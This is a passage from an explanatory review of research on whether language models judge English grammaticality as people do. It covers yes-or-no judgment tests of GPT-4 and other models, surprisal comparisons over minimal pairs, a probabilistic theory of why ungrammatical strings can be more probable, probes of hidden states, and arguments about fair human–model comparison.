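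GPT-4 still leaned toward answering "yes", though much less than text-davinci-003 had. It accepted 93.5 percent of the grammatical sentences and about 33 percent of the ungrammatical ones, so it answered "yes" about 63 percent of the time. Dentella and colleagues say that it did not show the yes-response bias, because it beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The gap between its acceptance of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences was about 61 points, compared with 14 for ChatGPT on the full set of 80. GPT-4 probably had not memorized the answers, because a model that had should have done about equally well on both kinds of sentence, although some exposure could still have helped it.

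GPT-4's answers were only slightly less stable than people's. A judge who randomly gave one answer 93 percent of the time would change answers about as often as GPT-4 did, and the equivalent figure for people is 95 percent. The researchers used GPT-4's default settings, so random word choice could account for some of its changes. When they counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4 and people.

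They also write that GPT-4's accuracy on ungrammatical sentences fell with repetition, but the change was not significant in their own analysis. Its accuracy on grammatical sentences did improve with repetition.

The paper presents all this as a test of whether larger models do better. By its figures, Bard has 137 billion parameters, ChatGPT-3.5 has 175 billion and GPT-4 has 1.5 trillion. The number of parameters is a reasonable measure of size, but the models differ in much else:

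- Google built Bard and OpenAI built the other two, so the training text and methods differed.
- The researchers describe GPT-4 as multimodal, meaning that it works with more than text, but do not describe the other two that way.
- ChatGPT-3.5 took the test seven months before the others, when the materials were less likely to have reached its training data.

Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 are also close in size, so there is only one large increase in size to study. GPT-4's advantage could come from its size, better training text, more human feedback or any mixture of these. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need several models with the same design, training text and training method but different numbers of parameters. Even then, they would learn only about that design and method. The paper therefore goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that larger size alone is unlikely to remove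 the remaining differences between models and people.

### Reasoning models and the tests of 2026

In December 2025, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, including Dentella, published a more critical report, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tested a newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. They gave it 26 prompts, some asking for judgments and others for sentences or tree diagrams, and then ran each prompt three more times. They reported simple accuracy scores, without statistical tests or a human comparison group.

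The model assessed 16 sentences in a single prompt. It rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, but also three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical. Models in 2023 showed the opposite pattern, accepting almost everything. This test is too small to show that reasoning models are generally too strict.

The answer key is again open to dispute. One of the rejected sentences was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul". Murphy and colleagues defend it by suggesting that Saul could be a painting of Saul, a pet or a robot that Jimmy might win. The sentence obeys the rules on that reading, but many English speakers would reject it too.

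The model also failed to object to "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" and to a center embedding without its middle verb. These are the same kinds of error as in the earlier tests. However, the prompts asked whether the sentences were "acceptable", and people often find comparatives like the first one acceptable. Dentella's earlier work had separated acceptability from grammaticality. More convincing evidence comes from a prompt in which "glart" was both a noun and a verb. The model judged "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" to be grammatical, although the last word has no role in the sentence.

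The report gives evidence of specific failures by one model, but its title makes a much broader claim. Murphy and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that they have no human scores. The model was no longer OpenAI's newest when the report came out, because GPT-5 had been available since August 2025. By October 2026, Huang and colleagues were testing GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.

No one appears to have published a test of 2026 models on the 2023 study's 80 sentences. The most similar large test is M-GATE, from August 2026, which uses new sentences in 30 languages. Burkert and colleagues scored its 53 models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgments and 0 for guessing. The best model reached 0.36, and most were near chance. If half the sentences were ungrammatical and a model favored neither answer, 0.36 would mean it judged 68 percent of them correctly.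 Letting models reason before answering had only a small effect on error detection, and made some of them worse.

Linguists wrote the M-GATE sentences around difficult features of each language and kept the ones that gave leading models the most trouble, so the low scores partly reflect how the sentences were chosen. They do not mean that current models are worse than GPT-4 was in 2023. The test shows that experts can still find sentences that current models misjudge, but not how often those models would misjudge the sentences Dentella used.

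## Measuring sentence probabilities instead of asking

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) object to questioning models directly because a model can learn grammar without learning the word "grammatical", much as young children do. They give the example of an imaginary model whose training text never contained the word. It could have learned as much about English sentences as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

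Their alternative is to skip the question and look at the probabilities the model gives to the words. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. The results are tiny, so researchers usually convert them to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

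Comparing the probabilities of unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would be misleading, because probability also depends on how common the words are. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "Snails died the old", which uses more common words, has a surprisal of about 49 bits, while "The ancient crustaceans expired" has about 55. The ungrammatical string is therefore about 64 times as probable.

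Researchers get around this with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. Futrell and Mahowald use this one:

- "The keys to the cabinet are on the table."
- "The keys to the cabinet is on the table."

Suppose a model gives the first five words a surprisal of 30 bits. These words are the same in both sentences, so they cannot affect the comparison. The model then gives "are" a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits, and "is" a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits. If "on the table" adds 8 bits to each sentence, the totals are 40 and 42 bits. The grammatical sentence is four times as probable, so the model passes.

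A program that saw only the previous three words, "to the cabinet", could not tell that the subject is plural. A model might also favor one verb because it is more common. To rule this out, researchers add pairs with a singular subject, where "is" is correct, so that a model that always prefers the same verb is wrong half the time.

### Pairs against a single cut-off

Hu and colleagues wrote a counterpart for each of Dentella's sentences, so that each pair had a grammatical and an ungrammatical version, and compared the probabilities that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 assigned to the two. The models gave the grammatical version the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs for every phenomenon except center embedding, where people also did no better than guessing. When Dentella and colleagues had asked text-davinci-003 directly whether sentences were grammatical, it had accepted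 most of the ungrammatical ones. The model's probabilities evidently contained information about grammar that its answers did not reflect.

Hu and colleagues also compared each sentence's surprisal, minus that of its counterpart, with the share of people who had accepted the sentence in the 2023 study. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, where −1 would be a perfect match. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more people tended to accept it. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because both measures tend to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The overall figures cannot show whether surprisal also predicts which ungrammatical sentences people accept, which would be stronger evidence that the models match people.

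Leivada and colleagues objected in their 2024 reply that fewer than half of the sentences in this analysis came from the original study. Hu and colleagues had to write new sentences to make pairs, so this matters less than the objection to using pairs at all. Leivada and colleagues argued that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it, so if surprisal indicates grammaticality, there should be a cut-off with grammatical sentences below it and ungrammatical ones above.

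The best cut-off they found in Hu's data classified only 60 percent of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003, about the same as when Dentella and colleagues asked the models directly. Even these figures are inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the labels. In a longer paper that year, Leivada, Günther and Dentella repeated the analysis with published probabilities from 13 other models. The best cut-offs classified 55 to 61 percent of sentences correctly, both in the 2023 set and in BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs.

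These results are compatible with near-perfect scores on pairs. For example, a model might give the bad sentence in each of ten pairs 4 bits more surprisal than the good one, with the good sentences at 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 110 bits. It would rank all ten pairs correctly. But a cut-off at 62 bits would wrongly reject the five good sentences above it and accept the four bad ones below it. That would leave 11 of the 20 sentences classified correctly, and no other cut-off would do better. Differences between pairs, such as length and rare words, affect surprisal much more than the difference within each pair.

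The longer paper also criticized Hu and colleagues for a "human-like paradox", calling a model humanlike without comparable data from humans. They had compared probabilities from models with yes-or-no judgments from people, and nobody can read sentence probabilities from a person's brain. The paper also alleged a double standard, because people had to judge single sentences while models only had to rank pairs.

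The first charge is partly right. Hu and colleagues did use human data, but not from people doing the same task. Researchers could fix this by asking people to choose the better sentence in each pair. The second charge concerns a real problem. The reanalysis replaced answers with probabilities and single sentences with pairs, and either change could have raised the scores.

A 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared the two methods using pairs of sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Hu and Frank showed models both "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better English sentence. They also compared the probabilities of the two sentences, which often gave better results. So asking does seem to hide some of what models know, even when they have a second sentence for comparison.

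Leivada, Günther and Dentella suggested that the models instead match human judgments because sentences that people find well formed are more common in the training text. The davinci models' training text is unlikely to have included most of the test sentences, however, so the models must have learned patterns that carry over to new ones. It remains unclear how far those patterns reflect sentence structure. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a simple program that counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, so a good score on pairs does not always require knowledge of sentence structure.

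### Why an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable

In 1957, Chomsky gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical but extremely improbable sentence. Its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", was also improbable, but ungrammatical. He predicted that if word strings were ranked by how closely they resembled English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be "scattered throughout" the list.

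Hu, Wilcox and colleagues turned this into a theory of what a sentence's probability consists of. They assume that a speaker has a message in mind and either puts it into words correctly or makes an error. The probability of a string of words is then:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here s is the string, m is a message, and g is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker makes an error. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message, P(g | m) is the probability that they follow or break the grammar when expressing it, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that this string is the result. The Σ means we add up the product of these three probabilities for every possible message and both values of g. To keep the mathematics simple, the researchers assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording.

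They illustrate the theory with GPT-2, which assigns more surprisal to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People on Earth talk about one moon much more often than about several. Suppose the message about one moon has a probability of 0.001 and the message about several has a probability of 0.000001. Suppose also that speakers make an error 1 percent of the time, and that the error is always a wrong verb ending. Then:

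- "The moon emerges": 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099
- "The moon emerge": 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- "The moons emerge": 0.000001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.000001

These invented numbers illustrate how an ungrammatical string can be ten times as probable as a grammatical one. The comparison is unfair because the two strings express different messages. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" express the same message, and the grammatical version is 99 times as probable.

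The theory led to three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

1. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because the sentences share a message. They did, and the correlation generally weakened as the meanings of the two sentences grew further apart.
2. Where a model sees a large difference in probability within a pair, people should see a large difference in acceptability. This held in both languages. The correlation weakened for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly in Chinese.
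3. Probability should separate good and bad sentences poorly once they are no longer in pairs. This was also true.

For the second result, people had rated each sentence on its own. The researchers then calculated the differences within pairs for both people and models. This partly answers the objection that people and models were held to different standards, though the people still gave ratings rather than probabilities.

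For the third prediction, the researchers pooled the sentences in five English collections and measured separation by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two models, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, never exceeded 0.75, even when the researchers adjusted the scores for length or word frequency. The same models ranked about 80 percent of the minimal pairs correctly.

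Mathematics also rules out any cut-off on raw probability for a whole language. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than a given bad sentence. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since there is no longest one, so a cut-off that rejects the bad sentence must also reject infinitely many good ones. This applies to any model that gives at least one ungrammatical string a probability above zero, however well it has learned the grammar. It does not by itself explain the overlap among the short sentences in Dentella's test, which could come from differences in their messages and words.

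The theory therefore answers the cut-off argument, because we would expect the probabilities of good and bad sentences to overlap even if a model had grammatical knowledge. But the method requires a researcher who already knows which feature to test and can write a matching sentence. It does not show whether a model can tell by itself that a single sentence is ungrammatical.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, supported this point with a new experiment on eight models. They changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". The ending "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is grammatical but an odd thing to crave, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. If surprisal specifically tracked grammar, the ungrammatical endings should have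 raised it most. Instead, they raised it less than the nonsensical endings and about as much as the odd ones.

They compare surprisal to a diner's expression of disgust. Either too much salt or too much oregano can cause it, so the expression alone does not show what is wrong with the dish. This is a good argument against reading grammaticality from surprisal alone, but it does not undermine minimal pairs, which are like two dishes that differ only in salt. Hu's theory also predicts that "cold laptops" will be very surprising, because hardly anyone wants to express that message.

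### Looking for the distinction inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for grammaticality in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. They used probes, simple programs that learn to classify sentences from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on sentences from newspapers and books and on copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had labeled. On BLiMP, with each sentence scored separately, the probes reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79 across six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for probability. The probes did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences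 from implausible ones, which suggests that they were detecting grammaticality rather than general oddness. They also beat the models' own answers when the researchers gave a few examples and asked for a verdict, which supports the original objection to asking.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's weights. To check that the probe was not just measuring probability, they trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Probes trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook worked on 94 percent of the BLiMP datasets in the best model,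 but only 13 percent in the smallest.

Li and Kim think their work settles that models can represent the distinction. This is reasonable for the larger models, but it doesn't show that a model can make the distinction itself. The researchers supplied the labels, at least by marking which training sentences were intact and which were damaged. Even with these labels, the probes made many mistakes, since an AUC of 0.79 means that a bad sentence outscores a good one about a fifth of the time. Millière and Rathkopf warn that the information researchers extract from a network sometimes contributes little to what the network does.

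### What would make the comparison fair

Dentella and colleagues want people and models to do the same task, judged by the same standard. Hu and colleagues reply that one should not judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. The same task can make extra demands on one kind of participant, and the resulting gap in performance may have nothing to do with the ability being tested.

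Millière and Rathkopf call such demands auxiliary factors. In humans, for example, nerves can make a student fail an exam despite knowing the material. For models, one such factor is having to put a judgment into words. Another is too little computation before answering, which researchers can sometimes fix by letting a model write out intermediate steps. A third is interference inside the network, when one process disrupts another that would have given the right answer.

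They also describe a test that was meant to treat people and models equally but favored the people. One team found that people beat models at verb agreement in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Participants in Dentella's 2023 study had a similar advantage because each judged only one type of sentence.

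Dentella and colleagues could reply that people judge single sentences easily, so a model that does it poorly is not humanlike. This is true if "humanlike" includes being able to talk about language. But the model may still have learned the grammar, and Millière and Rathkopf criticize the habit of denying that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. A program that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still add if the method works on new numbers.

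Their argument could become an excuse for any failure, which was Dentella's worry about tests that never count against a model. They partly guard against this by requiring that an auxiliary demand actually lower performance and be separate from the ability under test. Asking about grammaticality does lower performance, given Hu and Frank's results. Whether it is separate from the ability depends on what one means by knowing a grammar. Dentella and colleagues think this includes being able to tell good sentences from bad ones, so for them the judgment is part of the ability.

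Futrell and Mahowald care less about whether models are humanlike. They reject both Piantadosi's view that models make older linguistic theories obsolete and the view that models are irrelevant to linguistics. They treat a model as a working example of what a system can learn from text. They cite a 2015 review in which generative linguists said that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures. A model that reliably preferred the first kind of sentence would be evidence against that claim, even if it could not answer any questions about grammar.

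For that purpose, researchers need to control what the model has read and rule out shortcuts such as counting common word sequences, but they don't need to give people and models the same task. Even then, success would show only that the pattern can be learned from that text. Models typically read far more than a child hears, so to draw conclusions about children, researchers would also need to limit the amount of training text.
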